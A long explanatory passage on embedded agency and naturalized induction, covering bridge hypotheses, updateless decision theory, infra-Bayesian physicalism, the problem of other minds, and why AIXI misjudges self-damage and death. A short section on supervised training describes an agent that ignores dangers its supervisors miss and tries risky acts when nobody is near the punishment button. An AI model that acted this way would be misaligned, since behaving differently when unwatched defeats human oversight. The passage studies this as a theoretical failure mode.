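The same reader suggested defining an agent's goals in terms of what it observes. Soares replied that if one wants an agent to produce diamonds, its goal must concern real diamonds, not just pictures of them. Calculating the number of real diamonds from the agent's observations requires working out what the world is like, which is most of what an intelligent agent does. An agent therefore needs something like a bridge both to predict the world and to pursue goals in it.

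### A theory that claims to need no bridges

Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, told Bensinger in 2014 that the problem Bensinger was writing up might already have been solved. The usual kind of agent revises its beliefs after each observation and then chooses an action. An updateless agent instead chooses a plan that assigns an action to every possible input, without revising its beliefs about which world it is in. It judges each plan by the results in all the worlds it cares about.

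Dai started from the fact that mathematical truths have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for a counterexample to it will ever find one, whatever the computer is made of. An agent's decision is also a mathematical fact: the output of a certain algorithm for a certain input. The agent can therefore ask what would happen in each world if its algorithm gave a particular output for a particular input. It may be unsure whether some physical object runs its algorithm, but people can be equally unsure whether some machine is searching for counterexamples to Fermat. Dai concluded that this uncertainty is a general problem of applying mathematics to physical things, and that agents need no special bridges for their own experiences.

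Another participant applied the theory to the anvil. For each possible output, the agent works out what would happen in its models of the world. If the output is "drop the anvil", much less in the models then depends on the agent's algorithm, so the agent will choose something else unless it has very strange preferences. *Naturalized induction* also says that the problem of assigning probabilities to worlds affects the better-known evidential and causal decision theories, but not logical decision theories such as Dai's.

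Yudkowsky accepted that Dai's theory might explain one aspect of bridges, but listed what it left unsolved:

- It supplies no prior over universes.
- It has no exact method for finding the processes in a universe that compute the same thing as the agent.
- It does not explain how an agent can reason with a model that is smaller than the world, without simulating every atom.
- It does not explain how an agent made of parts should modify itself.
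- It does not cover cases where nothing settles in advance what counts as one of the agent's senses.

He also pointed out that the theory's equation ranges over plans that map sensory inputs to actions, so it takes the form of the inputs for granted. Dai answered that a preprocessor could put all sensory data into a standard digital format, and asked why anyone would need to do without a fixed boundary. Yudkowsky replied that the agent might add a new sensor, and something would then have to connect the new readings to the old plan.

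Dai agreed that the prior was unsolved, and expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to deal with several of the other items. Yudkowsky compared this to expecting that developing probability theory would also produce the one correct prior. Dai, unlike Yudkowsky, counted a problem as solved once he had reduced it to another that people would have to solve anyway. Bensinger thought that merging two problems is progress only if the merged problem is easier or we learn something new from it.

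Dai's argument removes one apparent mystery by treating the question of where an agent is as a question of what depends on its algorithm. But his theory still needs a way to recognise the algorithm in a physical world, which is the embedding rule that Soares lacked. It also helps less when the algorithm itself changes. If a drug makes a brain compute something else, the drugged brain's actions may no longer depend on the algorithm that chose to take the drug, in which case the agent has to predict them as it would predict anyone else's.

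### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that contains an embedding rule. Its hypotheses describe the world from outside, as the laws of physics do. The agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where this code is running. Kosoy explained to Filan that if the agent is in that universe, it should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere in a universe, the agent can more or less ignore that universe.

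The agent thus derives its bridge from the physical hypothesis and its own code, so the bridge adds no length to the hypothesis. The towel then causes no trouble, because a law that changes when one particular camera goes dark is very complicated. The agent can also have hypotheses about times before it existed, and so can use evolution or cosmology to explain why it exists. Kosoy regards such questions as meaningless for a Cartesian agent, which defines everything in terms of its own experience.

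This account depends on what it means for a physical world to run a program. Kosoy and Appel's test is, roughly, whether the program's output could have been different while the physical facts stayed the same. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, an agent doesn't know which, and the world consists of one lamp. Each hypothesis allows certain combinations of program output and lamp state.

| Hypothesis | Combinations allowed | Change the output but not the lamp | Conclusion |
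|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp shows the output | 1 and lit, 0 and dark | Not allowed | The world must be running the program |
| The lamp is always lit | 1 and lit, 0 and lit | Allowed | The world need not be running the program |

If the lamp shows the program's output, a lit lamp rules out an output of 0, so the lamp carries information about what the program computed, whereas a lamp that is always lit carries none. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform generalises this procedure and applies it to all programs at once, including the agent's own.

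The test fails if the agent has ordinary probabilities for the output. If the agent is certain that the output is 1, no hypothesis allows an output of 0, so the test implies that even the lamp that is always lit is running the program. The test would also always imply that the universe is running the sum 2 + 2. Giving each output a probability of 50 per cent doesn't help. Changing every 0 to a 1 would make 1 certain, which contradicts the 50 per cent, even though the lamp has not changed. The agent needs to leave the probability of the output open.

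Infra-Bayesianism is a general theory of learning under what economists call Knightian uncertainty. The agent works with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. Kosoy developed the theory for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment, which is the normal situation for an agent smaller than its world. In one of her examples, an agent receives a series of bits in which the even-numbered ones follow a rule it has thought of and the odd-numbered ones follow a rule it hasn't. An ordinary Bayesian agent may fail to learn even the rule for the even bits, because its wrong assumptions about the odd bits distort its other beliefs. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the rule for the even bits without assuming any rule for the odd ones.

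Planning for the worst case causes the theory's best-known difficulty. The test can show that a world must be running a program, but never that it isn't. With the lamp that is always lit, both possibilities remain open. If the program would simulate somebody in agony, a cautious agent would have to assume that the program is running in every world it considers, whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by requiring that the agent never count a world as worse for running more programs. But such an agent cannot consider any experience worse than no experience, as many people consider extreme suffering to be.

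The theory also assumes that the agent knows its exact source code, which no person does. A search for that code would miss a mouse, whose code is different, so an agent that wants to learn about itself from mice needs a looser standard of similarity. The theory specifies what an ideal reasoner should conclude, but it doesn't provide a practical way to search a universe for a program.

### Choosing a prior for bridges

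A critic can object that nobody has justified any particular prior over bridges, and that the choice affects what the agent believes about the world. If Cai had given the bridge with the northern exception a prior probability of 30 per cent instead of 10, Cai would have assigned the simple laws a probability of 55 per cent instead of 29 after seeing the cyan patch, and would have reached the opposite conclusion about physics from the same colours. Bensinger concedes that one might penalise complexity too much in bridges and too little in physical laws, or the reverse. He also worries that a method that suits one kind of brain might fail when the agent extends its visual system onto new hardware.

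For most everyday bridges, experiments make the prior unimportant. Cai could find out whether the exception is real by looking once at a grey tile to the north. But the prior still matters when bridges differ only about a change that Cai has never undergone. Under one bridge, Cai's colours stop if all the tiles in its brain turn white, and under another they continue. Both bridges fit everything Cai has seen, so its own data don't change the relative weights the prior gave them. Data about other agents can change those weights, but only if the prior already connects Cai's bridge with theirs.

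One proposal is to favour short laws of physics and bridges that need little computation. A bridge from a retina to an experience of red may be long to write down but quick to apply. This proposal has trouble with giant universes that carry out every possible computation, because a bridge there could look up the right answer with very little computation of its own. Infra-Bayesian physicalism leaves less to choose because the agent derives its bridge, but the approach still needs a prior over physical hypotheses.

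### Which experiences are one's own

Another objection is that nothing in a bridge hypothesis identifies the experience as one's own. The belief that a certain pattern of neurons goes with seeing red has the same form whether the neurons are one's own or a stranger's. Bensinger accepts that an agent can have bridge hypotheses about other agents' experiences, and that it may be hard to tell whether a hypothesis concerns somebody else or the agent's own future self.

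For now, the answer lies in how the agent uses its data. When Cai sees cyan, it changes its probabilities. When it believes that another tile sees cyan, it treats this as a fact about the world that its own data must support. The data in the formula are the ones that cause the agent to revise its beliefs, so it can identify them without a label on the bridge.

This doesn't settle which future experiences are the agent's own. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent is wherever its source code runs, and Kosoy says that modifying an agent can be viewed as a special case of destroying it. On that view, a drug that changed the code would destroy the agent, even if the drugged brain remembered its earlier life. Yet someone about to take a hallucinogen for the first time usually expects to see the colours herself. She can predict her brain's states from what happened in other people's brains, and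 a bridge can connect those states to experiences, but she also needs a reason to regard the experiences as hers.

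## From experiments on others to predictions about oneself

Bensinger's argument takes for granted, as most people do, that the person who swallows a drug is the person who will feel its effects. It explains how she could know something about those effects in advance. In the case of the hallucinogen, it has four steps:

1. The agent gives the hallucinogen to people, mice or simulated brains, and builds a model of how it changes what their brains do.
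2. The agent applies to those brains the bridge hypotheses it accepts in its own case, and so infers what the surrogates experience.
3. The agent accepts the similarity premise: it works like the surrogates in the respects that matter for the prediction.
4. The agent infers what it would probably experience if it took the drug.

Step 1 is causal, because it establishes what the drug does to a brain. Step 2 is interpretive, because it assigns experiences to physical states. Step 3 concerns the agent's place in the world, and step 4 is the conclusion.

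An agent that skips the experiments may know that it has a brain like other brains, and which of its brain states go with which colours, but it does not know what the drug does to any brain. An agent without bridge hypotheses can predict that cells in its visual areas will fire in an unusual pattern, but not that it will see anything unusual. An agent that rejects the similarity premise could be an expert on how the drug affects others and still have no particular expectation about how it would affect the agent itself.

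How much a missing bridge matters depends on what the agent wants to know. To predict whether it could still drive a car, the agent only needs to know that drugged people steer badly and that it is like them. To predict whether the drug would frighten it, the agent has to connect brain states with feelings. It also needs a bridge to predict whether its experiences would end at death. Someone can accept that brains stop working at death, and that hers will too, and still expect to go on having experiences. *The Problem with AIXI* mentions people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but that complete damage lets it escape to a better place. They disagree with Bensinger about the bridge, and watching more people die would not resolve that disagreement.

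Bensinger relies on two assumptions about similarity. To apply his own bridges to other brains, he must assume that brain states like his go with experiences like his. To reason back to himself, he must assume that the drug would put his brain into states like theirs. Either assumption can fail without the other. If someone's liver destroys the drug before it reaches his brain, the drug will do nothing to him, even though he may have the same bridges as everybody else. A perfect simulation of a brain might respond to a simulated drug exactly as the brain would, but philosophers would still disagree about whether it experienced anything.

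The argument supports only rough predictions. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger claims only that people form approximately accurate models of how new drugs, foods and injuries will affect their minds, and that they don't always manage even that. One reader, a parent, replied that unsupervised children would maim or kill themselves through this kind of mistake. Bensinger agreed that, besides being able to think of itself as part of the world, an agent needs a large and representative body of data, which small children don't have.

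### Giving the drug and watching people take it

Besides experiments, Bensinger mentions observing others die, suffer brain damage and take drugs. Observation alone can mislead when the people who take a drug differ in other ways from those who don't.

Suppose a hallucinogen has no effect on panic. At a festival, 60 per cent of the people who have missed a night's sleep panic, and so do 10 per cent of those who have slept. An observer watches 100 people who take the drug and 100 who don't. In the first group, 80 people have missed a night's sleep, compared with 20 in the second. She sees 50 people panic in the first group and 20 in the second, and will probably conclude that the drug more than doubles the risk. But if she tosses a coin for each of the 200 people to decide who gets the drug, each group will contain about 50 people who have missed a night's sleep, and about 35 people in each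 group will panic.

The coin-tossing experiment also fits the question she has to answer about herself. To decide whether to take the drug, she needs to know what it does when somebody gives it to a person in her condition. The usual outcomes among people who choose to take it may reflect whatever else those people have in common.

An experimenter can also create conditions she might never come across by waiting. She can give mice a series of increasing doses, or block one kind of receptor and see whether the effect disappears. She can save the state of a simulated brain and run it from there twice, once with the drug and once without. If any random events are the same in both runs, she can attribute the whole difference to the drug. She can't do this with a living person, who can't both take the drug and not take it starting from the same state.

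Experimenting on something else is safer than experimenting on oneself, and it also better fits what experimenters normally assume. They assume that they are free to choose any action regardless of the theory they are testing, and that how they chose it does not affect the result. A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* called this an effective strategy for understanding the world, but pointed out that it can fail when a machine aims a sensor at its own memory. Forming the intention to run an experiment changes the memory cells being studied, so the machine cannot run some of the experiments it would need. If the subject is a mouse in a cage, the experimenter's intentions are in her brain and not in the mouse's, so the assumptions are much closer to the truth.

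Some effects are so large and regular that we can identify their cause by observation alone. For example, we don't need a controlled trial to learn that an anvil falling on someone's head injures them, because nothing else the victims have in common could plausibly explain their injuries.

### From one's own mind to other minds

Step 2 raises the old philosophical problem of other minds, which is how anyone can know that other people think and feel. A traditional answer is the argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes a version that John Stuart Mill published in 1865. Mill argues that other people have bodies like his, which he knows from his own case to be a precondition of feelings. They also behave in ways that he knows are caused by feelings in his own case. He concludes that they have feelings too.

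Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, turned the argument into a general postulate. Suppose that whenever we can observe both of two kinds of event, A and B, we have reason to believe that A causes B. If we then observe A but cannot observe whether B occurs, B probably does occur. Likewise, if we observe B but cannot observe whether A occurs, A probably does. For example, I can observe both the burn and the pain when I burn my hand, but only the burn when a stranger burns hers, so I can use the postulate to infer her pain. In *Non-Demonstrative Inference*, the chapter on such postulates, Russell adds that analogy is only part of our reason for believing in other minds.

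Mill and Russell each start from one mind, their own, and draw conclusions about many others. Bensinger does the same in step 2, but then uses what he has learned from the others to make predictions about his own mind. This last inference can use evidence from thousands of cases to predict a single one.

The usual objection to the argument from analogy is that it generalises from a single case. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, quotes the philosopher John Dupré, who compares the argument to coming across a radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects emit complicated noises. A single case gives us no reason to think it is typical, and the argument is meant to establish whether consciousness is typical or peculiar to oneself. Some defenders, including A. J. Ayer, replied that a person has observed the connection between mind and behaviour many times and in many situations.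 Benham answers that all these observations are of one person, so they do not show that other people are the same.

Benham's own defence is that a large sample isn't necessarily representative, and that even a single case can be if the population varies little. A chemist can therefore learn something about gold in general by experimenting on one lump. Benham argues that an analogy is stronger the more relevant similarities and the fewer relevant differences there are between the two things, regardless of how many cases one has examined.

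The comparison with gold is of limited help. Chemists can generalise from one lump of gold because they have tested many samples of many elements and found that samples of the same element behave alike. Nobody has a similar record for minds, because each of us can observe only one directly. Benham's defence also requires knowing which similarities are relevant to having experiences, and he accepts that this problem remains.

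The argument is stronger when it starts from causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alec Hyslop warns against assuming that like effects have like causes. A stranger's groan resembles mine, but a loudspeaker could produce the same sound. It is safer to assume that like causes have like effects. If a physical state of my body causes pain in me, the same physical state should cause pain in someone else. This principle suits Bensinger's agent, which examines brains as well as behaviour.

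The main rival to the argument from analogy is an inference to the best explanation. Robert Pargetter argued that we should believe in other people's mental states, as scientists believe in electrons, because they explain what we observe better than the alternatives do. One alternative is that God works other people like puppets, and another is that I am the only person whose behaviour has mental causes. This inference doesn't rely on one's own case, so it avoids Dupré's objection, and it can also apply to animals that behave unlike humans. Andrew Melnyk replied that outward behaviour is not enough evidence without what we know from our own case. An agent might use Pargetter's inference alone to judge whether a drugged mouse sees anything, but it will probably also need its own experience to have any idea what the mouse sees.

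### How much the single-case objection matters

An agent that only wants to predict its own experience needs to assume less than Mill did. Suppose a pattern of brain activity, K, goes with seeing red in the agent but with seeing green in everybody else. The agent gives a drug to a hundred people, finds K in all of them, and wrongly infers that they see red. It then infers that the drug would make it see red too. This prediction is correct despite the mistake about other people, because the drug will produce K in the agent's own brain, where K does go with seeing red.

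The agent could even leave the surrogates' experiences out of the argument by using their brain states to predict its own brain state, and then applying its own bridge to that predicted state. Doubts about whether mice feel anything would not affect the prediction, as long as mouse brains were a good guide to what the drug does to the agent's brain. The single-case objection therefore threatens Bensinger's conclusions about other minds much more than his conclusions about himself.

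The agent still has to extend its bridge from brain states it has been in to states it has never been in. The extension is small if K is a stronger form of the activity that occurs when it looks at a red wall. If K is unlike anything that has ever happened in its brain, the bridge may not cover K at all. Ayer's reply fails as a defence of beliefs about other people, but it is useful here because the agent has tested its bridge thousands of times on the same mind whose experience it wants to predict.

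Critics have also objected that nobody can check the conclusion of the argument from analogy, because it is logically impossible to have an experience that belongs to someone else. Hyslop and Frank Jackson replied that nobody can refute the conclusion either. The objection is weaker against Bensinger's argument, which ends with a prediction about the agent itself. If the agent takes the hallucinogen, it can find out whether it sees what it expected. It can't check predictions about changes that it won't survive or remember.

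Norman Malcolm took from Ludwig Wittgenstein a deeper objection, to the phrase "in my own case". Malcolm thought it a fundamental error to suppose that we learn what pain is by looking inward at our own. If a word referred to something only I could observe, any use that seemed correct to me would be correct, so there would be no difference between correct and incorrect use. If Malcolm is right, an agent couldn't begin with purely private knowledge of its experiences and then wonder whether others had them too. It might still be able to predict that the drug would make it see things, since on his view the connection between seeing and behaviour is not just a correlation that each person discovers privately. Step 2 would need restating, but the experiments and the similarity premise would not.

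### Counting oneself among the surrogates

The similarity premise is indexical, since it connects a general account of brains to the one agent that must decide whether to take the drug. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell says that a scientific account of the world minimises such egocentric elements but can never eliminate them when it depends on experience.

Bensinger says that when he sees others take drugs or suffer brain damage, he can draw conclusions about "a whole class of similar agents that happens to include me". An agent may be unsure whether it belongs to the class, and it can express that doubt as a probability. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

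An agent tests a treatment on 20 surrogates, and it disables all of them. Beforehand, the agent considered every possible rate of harm for the class, from 0 to 100 per cent, equally likely. This is a uniform prior. If the rate is *r*, the probability that the treatment disables 20 out of 20 is *r* to the power of 20, so the probability that it will disable the next member of the class is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 r \cdot r^{20}\,dr}{\int_0^1 r^{20}\,dr} = \frac{1/22}{1/21} = \frac{21}{22}$$

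This is about 95 per cent rather than 100 because a class with a slightly lower rate could also have produced 20 out of 20.

The agent thinks it has only a 10 per cent chance of belonging to the class, and that if it doesn't belong, the treatment has a 1 per cent chance of disabling it. Its predicted risk is therefore 10 per cent of 21/22 plus 90 per cent of 0.01, which is about 10 per cent. Even if the treatment disabled 2,000 out of 2,000 surrogates, the predicted risk would rise only to 11 per cent, because most of the agent's uncertainty is about whether it belongs to the class.

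To reduce that doubt, the agent needs to find out how closely it resembles the surrogates, which it can do without undergoing the dangerous treatment. In the dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI's defender suggests giving a machine many "just-barely-safe" modifications, such as sticking a magnet to one of its fuses and letting it see that its right arm slows down. The defender wants these trials to teach the machine about its hardware directly, but they can also provide evidence of similarity. If the same magnet slows the surrogates' right arms, the machine has some reason to think it is built like them.

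Suppose the agent runs ten harmless trials, and responds as the surrogates did in all of them. In each trial, the probability of a match is 90 per cent if the agent belongs to the class and 50 per cent if it doesn't, so each match multiplies the odds of belonging by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The odds start at 1 to 9. Ten matches multiply them by about 357, which makes them roughly 40 to 1, or a probability of 97.5 per cent. The predicted risk is now

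$$0.975 \times \frac{21}{22} + 0.025 \times 0.01 \approx 0.93$$

The agent's estimate of its risk has risen from 10 per cent to 93 per cent without it trying the treatment or testing it on any more surrogates. Each mismatched trial would have divided the odds by five, so some mismatches would have made the result very different.

| Harmless trials | Probability of belonging to the class | Predicted risk from the treatment |
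|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One, which matches | 17% | 17% |
| Ten, of which eight match | 33% | 32% |
| Ten, of which nine match | 82% | 78% |
| Ten, all of which match | 97.5% | 93% |

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. If the agent drinks ten cups of coffee and stays awake after every one, it has learned little more than from the first cup, and its predicted risk should stay close to the 17 per cent for a single match. The trials must also be ones an outsider might well fail to match. If outsiders matched 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, ten matches would raise the predicted risk only to 26 per cent. Treating membership as yes or no is a simplification too. Bensinger thinks he resembles other thinking beings to varying extents, and an agent may resemble a mouse closely enough for one prediction but not for another.

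An agent that strongly doubts it belongs to the class can still learn from trials like these. If it starts by giving membership a probability of one in a million, thirty matches in thirty trials will raise this to about 98 per cent. But if it starts at zero, it will stay there, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. Such an agent can learn as much as any other about the surrogates. After watching the treatment disable all 20, it will correctly give a 21st a 95 per cent chance of being disabled, but it will go on putting its own risk at 1 per cent however many trials it matches. According to Bensinger, AIXI is in this position because none of the hypotheses it considers describes AIXI as one of the agents it observes.

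## Why AIXI cannot apply to itself what it learns about others

Bensinger claims that AIXI cannot count itself among its surrogates, even if it predicts them well. In the dialogue in *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI's defender points out that human brains are computable, so AIXI can predict them as accurately as any person can. Bensinger agrees, but replies that he also believes he is like those brains, while AIXI does not believe that it is like them.

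Suppose AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot. A booth gives 3 points to any robot that steps inside, but its magnetic field scrambles the circuits the robot uses to choose its actions. Each robot, whether or not it entered the booth, then plays ten rounds of a game with two buttons, where a light shows which button earns 1 point. A working robot scores 10, while a scrambled robot presses buttons at random and scores 5 on average. After watching a thousand robots go in, AIXI correctly predicts that the next one will end up with about 8 points, instead of the 10 it could get by staying outside. AIXI must now decide whether to go in itself.

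Bensinger gives three reasons why AIXI would not apply such a lesson to itself. No program can compute what AIXI does, so AIXI is missing from its own hypothesis space. The computable version, AIXItl, is too big for its own hypothesis space. AIXI's formula also assumes that AIXI's later actions will come from its own undamaged reasoning.

### No program computes AIXI

AIXI considers every environment that is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can produce estimates of the environment's probabilities that rise towards the true values, though nobody can tell how far they still have to rise. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute, because AIXI has to compare expected rewards. If the estimated reward for pressing one button is 0.5 and for pressing another is 0.4, both estimates may still rise and their order may change. Hutter notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that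 an algorithm exists whose output eventually settles on AIXI's action, but that one can never be sure it has settled.

An environment that contains a second AIXI has to show the first one the second one's actions. It can't send its best guess and correct it later, because the first AIXI will already have received the percept. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, such an environment falls outside the class AIXI considers, so proofs that AIXI learns its environment don't apply here.

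This mathematical result excludes only exact models. Any finite record of the second AIXI's behaviour fits some program, if only one that stores the whole record, so the first AIXI will always have hypotheses about its twin, but they are no longer guaranteed to become accurate. People manage without exact models of themselves or each other. AIXI's defender adds that a small program can describe a larger one in general terms, just as a brain can think about a galaxy and mathematicians can reason about uncomputable agents. Bensinger doesn't deny this, but answers that AIXI would not give such descriptions enough weight.

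### AIXItl exceeds its own time limit

Bensinger puts the size of AIXItl at roughly *t* times 2 to the power of *l*, and so concludes that no hypothesis of at most *l* bits could describe it. Hutter's definition supports only part of this. AIXItl works as follows:

1. It goes through all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps every program for which some proof shows that the program never overstates the reward its actions will bring.
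2. It discards programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to *t* steps. Each program proposes an action and claims a certain expected reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest claim.

The instructions for doing this are short, because their length grows only with the logarithm of *l*, *t* and the maximum proof length, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write those numbers down. But AIXItl may have to run about 2 to the power of *l* programs in each cycle, for up to *t* steps each. It therefore greatly exceeds its time limit, although it can stay within its length limit.

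The programs that AIXItl compares are ways of choosing actions (policies), not descriptions of the world. AIXItl judges them by the reward they would bring across all the environments that AIXI considers, including ones that are very slow to compute. Since AIXItl is computable, some of those environments contain it. But none of its policies has enough time to work out, step by step, what another AIXItl would do.

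Bensinger's objection applies to another agent that Hutter describes in the same work. That agent predicts with a mixture of environments limited to *l* bits and *t* steps. It needs even more time per cycle than AIXItl, so no environment in its mixture can run a copy of it.

Either agent can find out what a magnetic field does to its twin by watching the twin go into the booth, without simulating it. A lack of computing time therefore doesn't explain why the agent would follow its twin in.

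### The formula takes later choices for granted

AIXI's formula always includes a best action at every later step, so Bensinger concludes that AIXI predicts its future actions will result from having updated on its present memories. In the booth example, AIXI expects to see the light and press the right button each time, so it expects 3 points for going in and 10 from the game. That total of 13 is more than the 10 points it would get outside, so it goes in. If its circuits are like those of the other robots, it ends up with about 8.

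This mistake doesn't depend on computability. AIXI would make it even if one of its programs described the robot's circuits perfectly, as long as the program still had AIXI's actions determine which buttons the robot pressed.

In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader called V_V pointed out that some programs don't let AIXI's actions decide. After a certain point, these programs ignore AIXI's actions and hand control to a subroutine. The formula still picks a best action at each later step, but the choice makes no difference. For example, a program might press the buttons at random once the robot has been in the booth, and under that program going in is worth 8 points. If programs of this kind have a total probability of *w*, and the rest predict a perfect game, AIXI expects

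$$3 + 10(1-w) + 5w = 13 - 5w$$

points from going in. It will stay outside if *w* is above 60 per cent.

The formula therefore allows AIXI to represent damage to its own choices as a loss of control over the robot, but AIXI will act on this only if the programs that describe the damage have enough weight. V_V accepted that it was unclear how AIXI would learn to give them that weight in a world where some mistakes are irreversible. People seem to manage with innate beliefs and teaching, and V_V thought something similar might work for AIXI.

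### Which programs are shorter

AIXI's defender argues more generally that any naturalised agent people could build would presumably be computable, so AIXI's hypothesis space already contains a program that reasons as the agent would. The defender concludes that if this program predicts better than its rivals, AIXI will give it more weight and come to rely on it.

Bensinger replies that containing a good reasoner isn't enough. A system that ran every possible program and never updated would also contain a copy of him, but would ignore it. AIXI will rely on a naturalistic program only if it predicts percepts better than the others. He argues that for every such program, there are simpler ones that have made the same predictions so far but then predict something no naturalist would.

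Cyan, a commenter and Bayesian statistician, had the opposite intuition. A program that has learned how the world works already predicts what happens to computers under anvils. To predict that AIXI's experience will continue, it must treat one computer as an exception, which takes extra bits. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that any program that AIXI gives weight to must single out that computer anyway, because AIXI's percepts and actions connect with the rest of the world through it. Cyan answered that AIXI can learn this kind of special status from its data, and that it is consistent with naturalism, whereas an exemption from physics is false.

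The dispute partly depends on where a program connects AIXI's actions to its simulated world. Suppose it feeds them into the wires that run from the robot's computer to its arm. If the arm breaks, the simulated physics stops the actions from moving anything, so the program needs no extra rule, which supports Cyan. But the booth scrambles circuits that come before those wires. The program takes AIXI's actions from outside the simulation, so it keeps sending them down the wires whatever state the simulated circuits are in. To predict the robot's random presses, it needs an extra rule that disconnects AIXI's actions, which supports Bensinger.

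Nobody seems to have proved how much weight AIXI would give to either kind of program. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter prove that a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its percepts can fail to learn an environment that repeats each action back to it. The proof requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the variant would ever choose such actions itself.

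### Sensors and lessons

AIXI's defender also proposes several repairs. One is a scanner that reads each transistor in AIXI's computer and reports its state to AIXI as a 0 or a 1. AIXI could then learn how its circuits relate to its body and surroundings, and the defender thinks nothing more is needed. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still be confident that damage to its body could not corrupt its memories. It might foresee that the booth will make the readings disordered, yet expect to reason clearly about them.

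Another repair is supervised training. A person watches AIXI and presses one button to reward it and another to punish it, reducing its reward a little as it begins to lift an anvil or approaches a cliff. AIXI is very good at generalising, so after eight deadly things that bring punishment as they come near, it should be wary of a ninth. Bensinger has several objections:

- AIXI learns what its supervisors think is deadly. If it expects them to overlook an unfamiliar danger, it will expect no punishment and ignore the danger.
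- It learns to fear small punishments that soon end. If it suspects that there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, it may jump to find out.
- It will notice that punishments come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and may try the cliff edge when nobody is there.

The defender suggests making the punishment larger. Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left and expects to earn half a point at each, or 500 in total. It thinks there might be a full point per step at the bottom of the cliff, or 1,000 in total. If there isn't, it expects a punishment and then its usual 500 points. If it gives the large reward a probability of 5 per cent, a punishment of 10 points won't stop it from jumping, but 30 points will. At 50 per cent, the punishment has to exceed 500 points. Bensinger therefore thinks the punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could earn up to its horizon,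 and that avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI did.

Another problem for training is that AIXI's programs take its actions as inputs. AIXI can learn that a magnet on a fuse slows the robot's arm, as it learns about any other object. It is harder to teach AIXI about the circuits that choose its actions. Suppose a weak magnetic field makes the robot press left when it would otherwise have pressed right, and its memory records that it pressed left. AIXI will then treat left as the action it took. A program loses weight when it predicts a percept incorrectly, but no program predicts AIXI's actions, so the changed action doesn't refute any of them.

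Peterdjones, another commenter, argued that people don't learn perfectly from pain either, but most learn enough to avoid killing themselves, and that AIXI needs nothing better. Bensinger answered that a newborn who has never seen anyone hurt might drop an anvil on its head because it lacks data, a mistake that more data will correct. He contrasted this with a Cartesian agent, which might do the same because its prior is wrong, and more data may not correct that.

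### Adding death to the hypotheses

The defender next tries to make AIXI expect death. AIXI ignores rewards beyond its horizon, which might seem equivalent to being dead from then on, but its programmers set the horizon in advance, and an accident can destroy AIXI sooner. The programmers could also delete every hypothesis in which rewards continue after signs of imminent death, but they would have to specify in advance every pattern of pixels that counts as such a sign. Or they could put AIXI through a simulated hell before its working life begins, so that it would fear returning there if its body were destroyed. Bensinger objects that AIXI would either test this false belief and discard it, or be too frightened to test it, and the fear might then distort its other beliefs.

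A more direct method is to add a third symbol, 2, to the 0s and 1s that the programs print, and let it stand for death. AIXI could still predict a 2 followed by more 0s and 1s, so the defender removes all programs that print anything else after a 2, or allows programs to halt. Bensinger replies that the prior would still favour shorter programs that keep printing 0s and 1s.

The defender offers a counterexample. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff inductor might well expect 2 and then endless 0s. Bensinger accepts this, but doubts that AIXI's experience up to the edge of a cliff will look like a countdown. He expects a complicated series of ups and downs in which every run of 0s has so far been followed by a 1. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned or cut while making toast. However strange the accidents, they give the person little reason to think that another attempt will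 end the universe.

Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, commented in early 2025 that the standard AIXI already considers histories that end, because even without programs that halt, some programs loop forever and print nothing more. He wrote that the probability of such an ending eventually approaches zero, but he saw no reason why it couldn't be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

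Bensinger's argument about length is informal, and Wyeth's point shows how it could fail. Suppose a program simulates AIXI's laboratory and prints a percept each time the simulated camera delivers a picture. Once an anvil crushes the camera, the program waits forever for the next picture. It needs no extra bits to stop printing, but would need some to keep showing the laboratory. A slightly different program reads the camera's memory chip at every tick of a clock, so after the anvil falls it reads the wreckage and prints garbage. Neither Bensinger nor his critics have calculated which kind of program would have more weight.

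### Death as missing probability

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death formally without adding a new symbol. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 100 per cent. If it gives one percept 60 per cent, another 30 per cent and all others zero, 10 per cent is missing. The paper interprets the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, since an agent that receives no percept can take no further action.

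They prove that an agent which maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a permanent state with zero reward. Whether it avoids death therefore depends on whether its other rewards are above or below zero. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which this can be calculated. A safe action gives 1 point. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50 per cent chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives them. A point counts for half in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on.

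| Rewards | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given (1 and 2) | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Minus 3 points each (−2 and −1) | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |

Here, subtracting the same amount from every reward makes the agent prefer the dangerous policy, because death still counts as zero and zero is now the best outcome available. The same change would not affect the preferences of an agent that couldn't die. Martin and colleagues prove in general that an agent which knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

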